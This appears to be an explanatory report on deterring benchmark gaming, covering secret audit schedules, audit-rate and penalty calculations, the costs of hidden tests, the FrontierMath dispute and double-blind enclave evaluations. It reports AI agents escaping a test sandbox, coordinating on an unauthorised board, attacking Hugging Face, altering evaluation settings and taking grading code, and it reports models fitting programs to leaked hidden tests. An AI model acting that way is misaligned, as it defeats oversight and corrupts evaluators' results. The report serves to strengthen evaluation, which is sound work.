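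All of deVadoss's numerical results come from calculations and simulations, and none involves a language model. Although the proof that the sample is unbiased needs no experiment, the assumption that nothing gives the sample away has to be tested by one. deVadoss suggests giving a real software agent clues about which cases are in the sample, and measuring how much its behaviour on those cases differs from its behaviour on the rest.

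### Publish the rule, keep the draw secret

A sealed audit covers only the period its cases come from. If a company knows that the auditor will check March but not April, it can behave well throughout March, and the audit will accurately describe its conduct that month. The dates of future audits therefore have to stay secret too.

Burnat and Davidson simulated companies that report a figure in each of 12 rounds. One of the companies knew in advance which rounds the auditor would check. It reported honestly in those and added 5 percentage points in the others. None of the five auditing policies ever caught it. Even an auditor who checks more often after a suspicious finding never did so, because the planned checks found nothing suspicious. Choosing the rounds at random made no difference if the company saw which ones were drawn.

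Burnat and Davidson then kept the draw secret, telling the company only that the auditor would pick four rounds at random. They tested two simple strategies the company might use. When it added 5 points every time, it was caught in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 rounds. When it guessed a schedule and reported honestly in the guessed rounds, it was also caught in all 30, after an average of 2.1 rounds. This is expected, because the second strategy succeeds only if the company guesses all four rounds correctly, a 1 in 495 chance.

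The simulated companies don't weigh costs and benefits or learn from experience, so the result doesn't show how a real company would respond. An auditor can publish how often checks occur on average and how the draw works, but should keep the dates secret. It also helps to leave the total number of checks to chance. If a company knows there are always four a year, it knows after the fourth that no more are coming. If every round instead has a one-in-three chance of a check, there are still four a year on average, but the company can't tell whether the year's checks are over.

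### When the task description gives the test away

A tester who keeps the questions and the schedule secret may still describe the hidden test in a document that the tested party receives. This happened in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, the study of automated program searches. Three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, tried to make programs for graphics chips run faster. Each round, a model proposed a new version, and the search kept it if it scored better on the visible tests. After 10 to 15 rounds, the researcher ran the winner once on a hidden configuration, such as a different input size.

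The searches produced 53 winners that were at least 5% faster than the original program on the visible tests. Sixteen of them (30%) did not keep that improvement on the hidden configuration. Nine of these were tuned to the particular configurations in the visible tests. One of the nine ran about eight times as fast as the original on the visible tests and 10% slower on the hidden one.

For each of the three tasks whose descriptions revealed the hidden configuration, at least one model wrote part of its program specifically for that configuration. The four programs written this way passed the hidden test easily. The study counts them as successes, so the 30% understates how often programs were fitted to the test.

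The researcher then repeated the searches for these tasks with and without the revealing sentences. Without them, the four specially written parts disappeared. The overall share of programs that passed the hidden test hardly changed, but on one cryptographic task the leak had concealed a slowdown. GPT-5.5's program for that task ran 2.31 times as fast as the original on the hidden configuration with the leak, and only 0.68 times as fast without it.

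Removing a leak isn't always enough, because models can guess. One model prepared for a hidden configuration that used a standard size from a published cryptographic method, although nobody had told it to. *Gaming Without an Attacker* ends with six rules for testers, which amount to this:

1. Check every task description for hints about the hidden test.
2. Assume that the tested party already knows any condition that comes from a short public list. Unusual input sizes and changes in the statistical pattern of the data are harder to guess.
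3. Don't rely on written prohibitions, since a program can obey the wording and still defeat the purpose.
4. Search the code for parts that treat particular configurations specially, but run it on unexpected cases as well. One program had no such part and still ran at a third of the original speed on the hidden configuration.
5. Measure performance on the hidden test as well as correctness. Of the nine programs tuned to the visible configurations, eight gave correct answers on the hidden one but were slower than the original.
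6. Explain why each program failed. Two of the sixteen failures were harmless, because the original program was already running about as fast as the hardware allowed.

The second rule is probably the most useful outside programming. A tester conceals very little by hiding which of three well-known options they chose. The exact rates are less informative because the study used one type of chip and ran one search per combination of task and model.

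### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In all these cases the tester gave the information away, but in July 2026 the tested systems took it themselves. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. It ran them as agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, and had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' actual abilities. The agents got around the isolation and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

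METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November.

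Grading code is the program that decides whether an answer counts as correct. An agent that has read it may be able to pass without doing the task, even if it has never seen a model answer. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored more than to steal the answers. Keeping the questions and answers private is therefore not enough if agents can read the grading code.

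Most of the defences described so far assume that the tested party is a developer who wants a higher score, and that the model is just the thing being measured. In this incident the model was the tested party, and the developer was a tester who wanted an accurate result and had no reason to leak anything. Even a company that tests its own models honestly has to keep the grading code, settings and results records on machines that the models can't reach, which is one use for secure computing environments. It also has to discard the scores from any run in which an agent may have changed the settings, because nobody can tell what those scores measured.

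## How often must one audit, and whom, to make gaming unprofitable?

If the only consequence of gaming is that the evaluator discards an inflated score, a developer loses little by trying. Penalties deter gaming only if the developer expects to lose more from them than it gains by gaming. The expected loss depends on how often the evaluator audits, how well an audit distinguishes developers who game from honest ones, and how large the penalty is.

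### The lowest audit rate that deters gaming

Suppose an evaluator audits each participant with probability a. The audit has a detection power of b and a false positive rate of f, and every flag leads to a penalty F. Gaming brings in an extra amount g, which the participant keeps even after a flag. On average, a gaming participant then gains g − abF, while an honest one loses afF. Gaming doesn't pay if

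a(b − f)F ≥ g

False positives weaken deterrence because participants can be penalised even if they are honest. If an audit flagged honest and gaming participants equally often, b − f would be zero and no penalty would deter anyone.

In the running example, an audit with 500 public and 500 hidden items detects gaming 63% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of honest participants, so gaming raises an audited participant's chance of being penalised by 58 percentage points. If gaming is worth $100,000 and the penalty is $1 million, the evaluator has to audit at least 100,000/(0.58 × 1,000,000), or about 17%, of participants to make gaming unprofitable.

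At that rate, an honest participant expects to lose about $8,600 to false accusations. Putting the lowest deterring audit rate into afF shows what this loss depends on:

expected loss of an honest participant = gf/(b − f)

Doubling the penalty lets the evaluator halve the audit rate, but honest participants still lose $8,600 on average because the penalty cancels out of their expected loss. A better test reduces that loss. The two-stage test described earlier flags about 62% of gaming developers and 0.25% of honest ones, which cuts the expected loss to about $400, though the evaluator still has to audit about 16% of participants.

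An audit rate can't exceed 100%, so the penalty must be at least g/(b − f), or about $172,000 here. If the law or a company's assets limit the penalty to $150,000, auditing everyone with the 1,000-item test isn't enough. The evaluator can also make gaming less valuable. If half of the score's weight moves to sound hidden tests, and rewards are proportional to the score, the same inflation of the public result is worth only $50,000, and an audit rate of 8.6% is enough. In the first version of their federated learning paper, Kim and colleagues likewise calculate that the penalty needed to keep gaming within a set limit falls quickly as the share of hidden challenges grows.

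Modest gaming can be harder to deter than serious gaming. Suppose a developer inflates its public results by 2.5 points instead of 5 and earns half as much, $50,000. The audit's power falls from 63% to about 26%, so deterrence takes an audit rate of about 24%. An evaluator who audits 17% of participants makes 5 points of inflation unprofitable but leaves an average profit of about $14,500 for 2.5 points. Deterring a single point would take a rate of about 36%. The evaluator can make each audit longer, which raises its power, or accept small distortions.

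### When the auditor would rather not audit

The calculation assumes that the evaluator carries out the audits it has announced. But if deterrence works, every audit examines an honest participant, and the evaluator could save money by skipping it. Participants who expect this will start gaming, which makes audits worthwhile again. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out a simple version in which inspections never err. An inspection costs the inspector k, and catching a violator is worth r. If the two sides choose at the same time, no fixed pair of choices is stable, so both have to act at random. In the only equilibrium,

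share of participants who game = k/r

audit rate = g/F

Suppose an audit costs $20,000, catching a gaming participant is worth $200,000 to the auditor, g is still $100,000 and the penalty F is still $1 million. Then 10% of participants game, and the auditor checks 10% of all participants. If the penalty doubles to $2 million, the auditor checks only 5%, but 10% of participants still game.

This happens because each side's behaviour must keep the other indifferent. If fewer than 10% of participants gamed, audits would cost more than they brought in and the auditor would stop, so gaming would return. The penalty doesn't affect the auditor's costs or rewards, so it can't change that 10%. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a more general version of the game, whose equilibrium also includes some inspection and some violation.

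Tsebelis (1990) applied this reasoning to crime and concluded that, under a wide variety of conditions, a more severe penalty "has no impact on criminal behavior at equilibrium". *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls the result misleading for tax evasion, partly because the players' payoffs depend on each other. If the auditor in the example keeps the fines, so that the fine affects both players' payoffs, catching someone is worth $1.2 million instead of $200,000. By the formula, the share who game then falls from 10% to 1.7%, and doubling the fine cuts it to 0.9%. But an auditor who profits from fines also has a reason to flag honest participants.

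Committing to an audit rate in advance changes the result even more. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) recounts game theorist Michael Maschler's observation that an inspector who announces and commits to essentially the same random strategy as before obtains full compliance for as long as inspections remain. In the example, a binding audit rate of 10%, or very slightly more, reduces gaming from 10% to zero. This requires almost no extra audits, but the auditor must carry out even those it would prefer to skip.

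An evaluator can make its audits hard to skip by paying for them in advance, publishing how many it has completed, and using a public source of random numbers to choose which participants to audit. If the evaluator is bound to its audit rate, a larger penalty also helps when its budget is small. In this example, an evaluator that can afford to audit only 5% of participants can deter gaming with a penalty of $2 million but not with one of $1 million.

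### Rewarding people who pass an audit

Economists have studied binding audit rules since the 1970s as "costly state verification". In Robert Townsend's 1979 model, a borrower knows how much a business has earned, but a lender can find out only by paying for an audit. The two agree in advance which of the borrower's reports will lead to an audit. Kim Border and Joel Sobel in 1987, and Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png in 1989, analysed rules that fix the probability of an audit in advance.

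In Border and Sobel's model, people gain by understating their wealth, so the best rule audits low reports more often than high ones. Participants in an evaluation gain by overstating their performance, so the same logic favours auditing high scores more often. Both pairs of economists also found that the best rule rewards people when an audit shows they were honest.

A reward fits easily into the deterrence condition. If every participant who passes an audit receives R, the condition becomes

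a(b − f)(F + R) ≥ g

because a gaming participant now risks losing the reward as well as paying the penalty. In the running example, a reward of about $53,000 would exactly offset the average loss of honest participants, and the required audit rate would fall slightly, from 17.2% to 16.4%. If nobody games, the fines that the evaluator collects by mistake cover the rewards. An honest participant with bad luck would still lose $1 million, so rewards make a scheme fairer on average but don't replace an appeal.

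### When raising the pass mark can't work

Most research on strategic classification lets an institution respond to gaming only by changing its decision rule. If applicants can easily fake some piece of information, the institution has to give it less weight, even if it is useful. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits to the model, with a separate detection probability for each piece of information.

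In their main example, a lender has rejected an applicant who values acceptance at 1. The applicant could earn a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or overstate their assets, at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught would cost them another 2, the lost acceptance plus a penalty of 1. If the lender detects 5% of false claims, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, lying costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential.

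Audits can therefore lead applicants to improve instead of gaming the evaluation, but only if they can afford to improve. If the credential cost more than 1, an applicant deterred from lying would give up.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also describe a case in which no pass mark does better than rejecting everyone. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants are qualified, and all 40 have the highest possible score, 100. The other 60 have a score of zero but can fake 100 for a fifth of what acceptance is worth to them. Any pass mark up to 100 therefore admits everyone, and a higher one admits nobody. If each qualified applicant accepted counts as +1 and each unqualified one as −1, accepting everyone gives −20 and accepting nobody gives zero.

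If anyone caught again loses 2, an audit that detects 40% of fakes makes faking unprofitable. The institution can then accept only the 40 qualified applicants, for a total of 40. If the audit also wrongly flags 4% of qualified applicants, the expected total is 38.4, minus the cost of the audits.

A lottery does much worse here than it did in Braverman and Garg's examples. If the institution rejects everyone who scores zero, it can give applicants who score 100 at most a 20% chance of acceptance without making faking profitable. On average, it then turns away at least 32 of the 40 qualified applicants. Also accepting some low scorers at random wouldn't help, because most applicants are unqualified.

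The example depends on the upper limit on scores. Without it, the institution could set a pass mark of 500. Faking 500 points would use up the whole value of acceptance for an unqualified applicant, while a qualified applicant would need only 400 more points. The decisions would be correct without any audits, but qualified applicants would have to use up 80% of that value on faking. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti count this as a full success because here they measure only the accuracy of the decisions.

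A saturated benchmark has a similar problem. If one developer scores 99% honestly and another does so by memorising answers, no pass mark can separate them, but an audit with new questions might.

### More auditing is not always better

Once audits are frequent enough to deter everyone who would game, more of them can only harm honest participants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, in a simple version of their model, decisions are most accurate at the lowest audit rate that deters gaming, provided that deterrence is worth the false accusations that audits produce. At much higher rates, qualified applicants stop applying. In the running example, a small laboratory that values taking part at only $8,000 would stay away even at the lowest deterring rate, because its expected loss would be $8,600.

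Participants also differ in how much they can lose. Deterring a start-up that could pay at most $500,000 before going bankrupt takes an audit rate of 34%, twice the rate for a company that could pay $1 million. If the evaluator uses one rate for everyone, setting it high enough to deter the participants with the least to lose may cost more than it is worth. Some gaming can therefore remain under the best available policy, so gaming alone doesn't prove that the audits are failing.

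Deterrence also depends on what participants believe the audit rate is. If they think the evaluator audits 5% of them when it audits 17%, gaming still looks profitable to them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume a published rate for this reason.

### How large should the penalty be?

An evaluator can deter gaming equally well with many audits and small penalties or with few audits and large penalties, and the second policy costs the evaluator less. Honest participants lose the same amount on average under both, but large penalties fall on fewer of them. With a penalty of $1 million and an audit rate of 17%, about 0.86% of honest participants lose $1 million in each round. With a penalty of $2 million and half as many audits, 0.43% lose $2 million. If the harm grows with the square of the penalty, because a large enough fine closes a company, the larger penalty does twice as much harm in total.

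Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that ignores this harm chooses the largest penalty allowed and the fewest audits, whereas someone who counts the harm generally prefers smaller penalties and more audits. When they assume the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the best penalty doesn't depend on the profit from gaming, so if gaming becomes more profitable, the evaluator should detect more of it and leave the penalty unchanged.

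Kim and colleagues simulated federated learning with 30% of participants gaming. When they made penalties five times as strong, welfare rose from 0.316 to 0.340 and the Price of Gaming fell from 0.668 to 0.643. Participation hardly changed, falling from 0.637 to 0.632. Welfare was 0.952 when all participants were honest, so the stronger penalties recovered about 4% of the welfare lost to gaming.

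The small effect is weak evidence about deterrence, because the simulated participants had fixed strategies and couldn't stop gaming in response to a penalty. Welfare per participant rose from about 0.50 to 0.54, perhaps because some gaming participants left and honest ones took their places.

Penalties can also discourage useful behaviour. Two hospitals that share information on calibrating their equipment might improve the shared model, but their contributions would resemble each other and might set off a collusion alarm. Kim and colleagues define two limits on the strength of penalties. Harmful gaming stops being worthwhile above the lower limit, and so does useful cooperation above the upper one. They recommend choosing a penalty between the two, and claim to prove that the penalty that deters gaming never exceeds the one that deters cooperation.

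A simple counterexample shows that the claim is false. Suppose gaming gains a participant 10 and useful cooperation gains each partner 1. Either one adds one unit of exposure to penalties, compared with ordinary honest behaviour. If a unit of exposure costs α, the profits are:

- gaming: 10 − α
- cooperation: 1 − α

Cooperation becomes unprofitable when the penalty α exceeds 1, but gaming stays profitable until α reaches 10, so any penalty between 1 and 10 discourages cooperation without deterring gaming. The example meets all the theorem's conditions because harmful gaming and useful cooperation both exist without penalties, and gaming carries more exposure than an honest alternative. The error is in the last step of the proof, which infers that the two limits are in the right order even though the range of suitable penalties may be empty.

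Each limit equals the gain divided by the extra exposure, so a suitable penalty exists only if cooperation gains at least as much per unit of extra exposure as gaming does. In the example, an operator could meet this condition by letting partners register their cooperation in advance. If registration cuts their exposure from 1 to 0.05, cooperation is worthwhile until α reaches 20, and any penalty from 10 to 20 works.

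The simulation doesn't show that such a range exists in practice. Kim and colleagues take the steady participation rate as a sign that penalties didn't discourage cooperation. But participants could stay in the system and stop cooperating, and the simulation doesn't model that choice.

### Choosing whom to audit

Kim and colleagues recommend a greedy method for an evaluator with a limited budget. The evaluator estimates how much each possible audit would reduce gaming, chooses the most useful one, re-estimates the others, and repeats until the budget runs out.

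Suppose an audit of an AI developer also reveals whether the companies that supply its training data are leaking test questions. Checking a supplier is worth 1 unit, but checking it a second time adds nothing. The evaluator can afford two audits:

| Developer | Suppliers that an audit would check |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |

The greedy method starts with A, which is worth 4 units. B and C would then each add only one new supplier, so the total is 5 whichever it picks next. Auditing B and C instead would have checked all six suppliers, so the greedy method achieves 83% of the best possible value.

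A classic theorem shows that the greedy method, which picks the most useful available audit at each step, always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value if two conditions hold. Adding an audit must never reduce the total value, and returns must diminish, meaning that an audit adds at least as much to a small set of audits as to a larger set that includes the small one. If the budget allows n audits, at least one available audit then closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap to the best value, so the greedy pick does too. With two audits, at most half the gap remains after the first and a quarter after the second, which guarantees 75% of the best value. The guarantee falls towards 63% as the number of audits grows.

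The theorem requires every audit to cost the same. When costs differ, the guarantee can fail even if the evaluator always chooses the audit with the highest value per unit of cost. Suppose the budget is 10, one audit costs 1 and is worth 2, and another costs 10 and is worth 10. The evaluator chooses the first audit and has too little left for the second, so the method achieves only 20% of the best value. The first version of Kim and colleagues' paper incorrectly extends the guarantee to audits with different costs, but the revised version covers only audits of equal cost.

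Audits don't have diminishing returns when they are useful only in combination. Suppose a developer can inflate its score either by training on leaked questions or by reporting only its best runs. If the evaluator checks for only one, the developer uses the other, so the two checks are worth 10 units together but nothing separately. Two unrelated checks are worth 1 unit each. With a budget of two checks, the greedy method chooses the unrelated ones and gets 2 units out of a possible 10. The same problem can arise in choosing which participants to audit, if two of them collude and the evidence appears only when the evaluator audits both.

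Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best allocation of auditing is NP-hard when participants have several ways to game and the total amount of auditing is fixed, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. If the evaluator can instead pay for each additional unit of auditing, an efficient method can find the allocation that maximises the value of deterrence minus the cost of auditing. Even with a fixed budget, an evaluator can find the best allocation by working through the relevant combinations if there are only a few ways to game.

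All of these methods need estimates of how profitable gaming is and whom an audit would deter, which the evaluator rarely has at the start. The evaluator also learns little from participants it has already deterred, because their honest behaviour doesn't show whether a lower audit rate would have been enough. To find out, it has to try different rates and accept some mistakes.

### Why some audits must stay random

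The greedy method chooses a specific list of participants. Participants who can predict that they aren't on it can game the evaluation without risking an audit. Suppose 100 participants all face the gains and penalties of the running example, and the evaluator can run 20 audits. Auditing the same 20 participants every time deters only those 20, whereas drawing 18 at random each time deters all 100, because everyone faces an audit rate of 18%.

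Developers can predict whom the evaluator will audit without seeing the list. If the evaluator always audits those with the largest drop between public and hidden scores, developers will look for ways to game the evaluation that keep this drop small. If the evaluator also audits at random, these developers can still be selected.

Random audits also let an evaluator estimate how common gaming is among all participants. An evaluator who audits only suspicious participants never learns how many of the others are gaming, so its idea of what looks suspicious may stay wrong for years. When Kim and colleagues estimated the Price of Gaming from random samples of participants in their image-classifier experiment, the typical sampling error was 0.022 with 10% audited, 0.011 with 25% and 0.006 with 50%. Their threshold for action was 0.05, so the smallest sample could easily put a borderline case on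 the wrong side.

An evaluator can combine random and targeted audits. With 30 audits for 100 participants, it could choose 18 of the 100 at random, which is enough for deterrence, and use the other 12 audits on the most suspicious cases. An honest participant who looks suspicious would almost certainly be audited, with an expected loss of about $50,000 under the 1,000-item test, compared with about $9,000 for an honest participant subject only to the random audits. Using the two-stage test for the targeted audits would reduce the $50,000 loss to about $2,500.

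## What do hidden tests cost in money, openness and trust?

Audits and repeat tests need a steady supply of hidden items, and someone has to write, check, run, protect and eventually replace them. The cost of one round of testing is

cost per round = n × (w/t + r) + S

where n is the number of items, w is the cost of writing and checking one item, t is the number of rounds it stays in use, r is the cost of running it in one round, and S is the fixed cost of security per round.

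### Writing, running and protecting the items

Suppose each hidden item costs $300 to write and stays in use for four rounds. If the public score is already precise, detecting 5 points of inflation takes roughly 400 items, which cost $30,000 a round. Detecting 2.5 points takes roughly 1,600 items and costs $120,000 a round, four times as much. Retiring every item after a single round would quadruple both figures.

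Test makers rarely publish what they pay for questions, but Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety offered $500,000 in prizes to question writers for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions released in 2025. That is about $200 for each question in the final set. The figure excludes staff time, and contributors could also become co-authors of the paper, so a company buying private questions would probably pay more.

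Faulty items raise the price of the usable ones. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) reports that audits of widely used agent benchmarks often find serious flaws, such as incomplete grading programs and test software that agents can exploit. If 30% of items are broken, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro, each working item in the example costs about $430. Steunebrink recommends that domain experts write or specify the tasks, which should reduce faults but makes each item more expensive.

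Leaks shorten the time over which an evaluator can spread the cost of writing a test set. Suppose a set has a 20% chance of leaking in each round and has to be replaced once it leaks. A set planned for four rounds then lasts about three on average, so the cost of writing its 400 items rises from $30,000 to about $41,000 a round. If nobody notices a leak, the evaluator spends nothing extra but gets misleading scores.

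Running the tests can cost more than writing them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks, or $1.84 a run. At that price, testing 20 systems once on 400 items costs about $14,700. Longer tasks need more equipment and calls to the model. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge and Jibbscript, 2026) describes tasks in which an agent works on a whole software project through tens or hundreds of steps, and a second AI model may grade the result. If each run cost $50, testing the same 20 systems would cost $400,000, over three times the price of writing the items.

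Running a public test also costs money, but developers can do it themselves. With a hidden test, the evaluator has to run every system or pay for a secure place where someone else can run them.

Security costs are mostly fixed. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, Google's system for running AI models on users' private data in the cloud. At an assumed $2,000 a day, a review of that size would cost $200,000, or $10,000 a round if it covered 20 rounds. A system for one benchmark might need a smaller review, but major changes might require a new one.

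With these assumptions and the cheaper agent runs, a round with 400 items costs about $55,000 and a round with 1,600 items about $189,000. Security makes up 18% of the first total and 5% of the second. Sharing a secure system could therefore save money for small benchmarks, though a break-in would then expose all of them.

Few independent groups can afford such sums every few months. In *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI*, the data company Snorkel AI announced $3 million in grants for open benchmarks because academic and open-source teams often run short of resources. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) calls independence and resourcing the central institutional challenges of AI evaluation. The two are connected because the organisations with the most money for tests often sell AI models or training data.

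### What outsiders can no longer check

OpenAI was able to report faults in SWE-Bench Pro, another company's benchmark, because the tasks were public. The benchmark also has a held-out part that mirrors the public one and may contain similar faults, but outsiders can't check it. If 30% of the held-out tasks rejected correct solutions, a perfect system would score only 70%, and the system's developer would have no way to prove that the test was wrong.

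Outsiders can't reproduce the result either. They have to trust that the evaluator gave every system the same tools, time and number of attempts, and that nobody chose the settings after seeing the scores. They also can't judge whether the test suits their own needs. A hospital in Dave and colleagues' simulated market would have seen clinical scores rise without learning that the hidden test had merely changed what it gave credit for.

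Secrecy also gives power to whoever holds the test. The holder decides which skills to measure, which companies to test first and which complaints to answer. If the holder also sells training data, it can profit from knowing what the test contains, even without revealing any questions.

### Private questions with a public design

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose hiding only part of a benchmark. They separate its content, meaning the questions, answers and scoring rules, from its design, which covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They want private content and a public design, and compare five existing tests with that ideal:

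| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, Stanford's collection of language model tests | Public | Public, with detailed documentation |
| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards | Private | Broad categories public, details hidden |
| Chatbot Arena | New questions from visitors, public scoring formula | Partly public |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test, run by the US standards institute NIST | Private | Published protocols, few details of tasks |
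| SAT, the American university admission test | Private while in use | Public, with studies of how scores predict university grades |

The SAT shows that people can accept a secret exam if they can read its specifications and the research on its results. AI tests are harder to keep secret because a company that runs its own model can record every question an evaluator sends, while a student remembers only a few. NIST, a government institute, has no commercial stake in the results of its tests and publishes detailed error rates, including differences between demographic groups. Scale AI also publishes information about its methods, but it supplies training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues warn that this data may resemble the tasks in Scale AI's tests, which would give its clients an advantage.

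HELM publishes its questions, outputs and scoring programs so that anyone can check them, but this also makes contamination more likely. It still withholds some medical items, to protect patients rather than to prevent gaming. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, describes a service that tests medical AI on patient data without showing the data to the developer or the model's code to the hospital.

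Secret tests are still less common than open ones. Of 47 benchmarks that leading AI companies cite, CodeSOTA's *Every lab quotes the same benchmarks. How many can you train on?* classifies 33 as fully open and 13 as held-out, private or live.

Content and design are harder to separate than the proposal suggests. Truong and colleagues count the formula that combines the results as content, and cite Chatbot Arena to argue that evaluators should hide it too. But a user who doesn't know how much each skill counts can't tell whether a ranking is relevant. Hiding the Arena's formula also wouldn't have stopped companies from publishing only the best of many versions.

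Developers can also see from a public design what to prepare for, so a narrow design still encourages narrow training. The five case studies can't show how large this effect is, or how much trust a public design creates, because the researchers rated the tests by judgement and measured neither.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

The holder's financial ties can damage trust in a secret test even if nobody proves cheating. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI presented FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who had written problems for it hadn't known.

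Epoch admitted in January 2025 that it should have been more open, and explained that its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch later clarified that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them as a holdout.

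When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The released model differed from the one announced in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, and the set of problems had changed, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. But because OpenAI had paid for the test and could read most of the answers, outsiders had reason to suspect that it had trained on them, and they couldn't check.

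The holdout reduced this problem but didn't solve it. OpenAI could still see the 50 problem statements, so in principle it could have paid mathematicians to solve them or trained its models on similar problems. The holdout is also so small that, at a score of about 25%, comparing it with the other 250 problems would have at least an 80% chance of detecting inflation only if the inflation was about 17 points or more. Disclosing the funding and access before the first score appeared would have cost much less than writing more problems, and would have let readers judge that score.

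### A test in which neither side sees the other's secrets

An evaluator could keep its questions from a developer by getting a copy of the model, but developers rarely agree to provide one. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that officials and developers increasingly treat the theft of model weights, the numbers that define a trained model, as a security risk. Evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers instead and rely on a promise from the developer not to record them.

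On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot that avoids both options. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) call the pilot double-blind because the evaluator can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the questions. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

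The tests took place in a secure enclave, a computing environment that the chip itself isolates from the rest of the machine. The chip encrypts the memory with a temporary key that software outside can't read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The developer provides a mock version of the model, so that the evaluator can write its test code without access to the real one.
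2. One party starts the enclave. The chip signs a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the software inside.
3. Each party compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. A changed program would have a different fingerprint.
4. The parties upload the model, questions and code through encrypted connections. They can hide parts of their code, but those parts may use only approved operations that can't send data out.
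5. Once both parties have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

No model had ever processed AVERI's questions, which covered subjects such as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves. Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software that coordinated the test.

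Trask and colleagues estimate that less than 5% extra computing is needed, a figure that comes from the chip maker NVIDIA. They found that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review, but they don't give the total money or working hours required. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports an earlier trial of a similar system, run in 2024 with the British AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, using an old public model and five rows of public data. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, of which only 71 seconds went on transferring data and computing. Everyone was on the same call, and the 28 minutes don't include getting permission from each organisation beforehand.

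### What the pilot still asks people to trust

The technical paper is more cautious about privacy than the announcement, which says that cryptography can verify it for both sides. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against them. In this pilot, the cloud provider was Google, whose model was being tested. Google's services also signed and checked the report of what software was running. Outsiders couldn't fully rebuild one layer of that software to confirm its fingerprint.

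Some of Gemini's code also used Google's own components, which would have taken too much engineering work to replace, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code or limit all of it to approved operations. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Stealing the questions would still have been much harder than reading them in a server log. The pilot therefore reduced the need to trust Google but didn't remove it. A repeat with Gemini would be more convincing on hardware that belongs to neither party, like the Microsoft cloud used in the 2024 trial.

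Everyone also has to trust the chip makers, in this case Intel and NVIDIA. *AViD Workshop 2026* makes the same point about confidential computing in general. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in secure chips, including vulnerability to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier design for running benchmarks in enclaves, the signed fingerprint covers the enclave's software, so users can reject versions with known flaws, but this doesn't protect them from undiscovered ones.

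Larger models will be harder to test this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many connected processors. The figure of less than 5% may not hold for these models, and the traffic between processors could reveal information about a model.

An enclave keeps a test secret but doesn't improve it. The pilot by Trask and colleagues showed that the procedure works, but they report no scores, so we can't tell how much a leak would have changed the result. The model might also have recognised the questions as a test, and outsiders still can't tell whether the questions were good. The enclave also doesn't show that customers use the same model that the evaluator tested. Signed outputs might eventually show this, and Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that links each output to a particular set of weights.

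### The case for open evaluation

In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2026) at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face argue for more openness, because private methods, code and data are harder for others to examine or build on. Openness also saves money, because a team that can reuse existing tasks and software can spend its budget on expert knowledge and checking. Reuse lowers w in the cost formula for every later benchmark.

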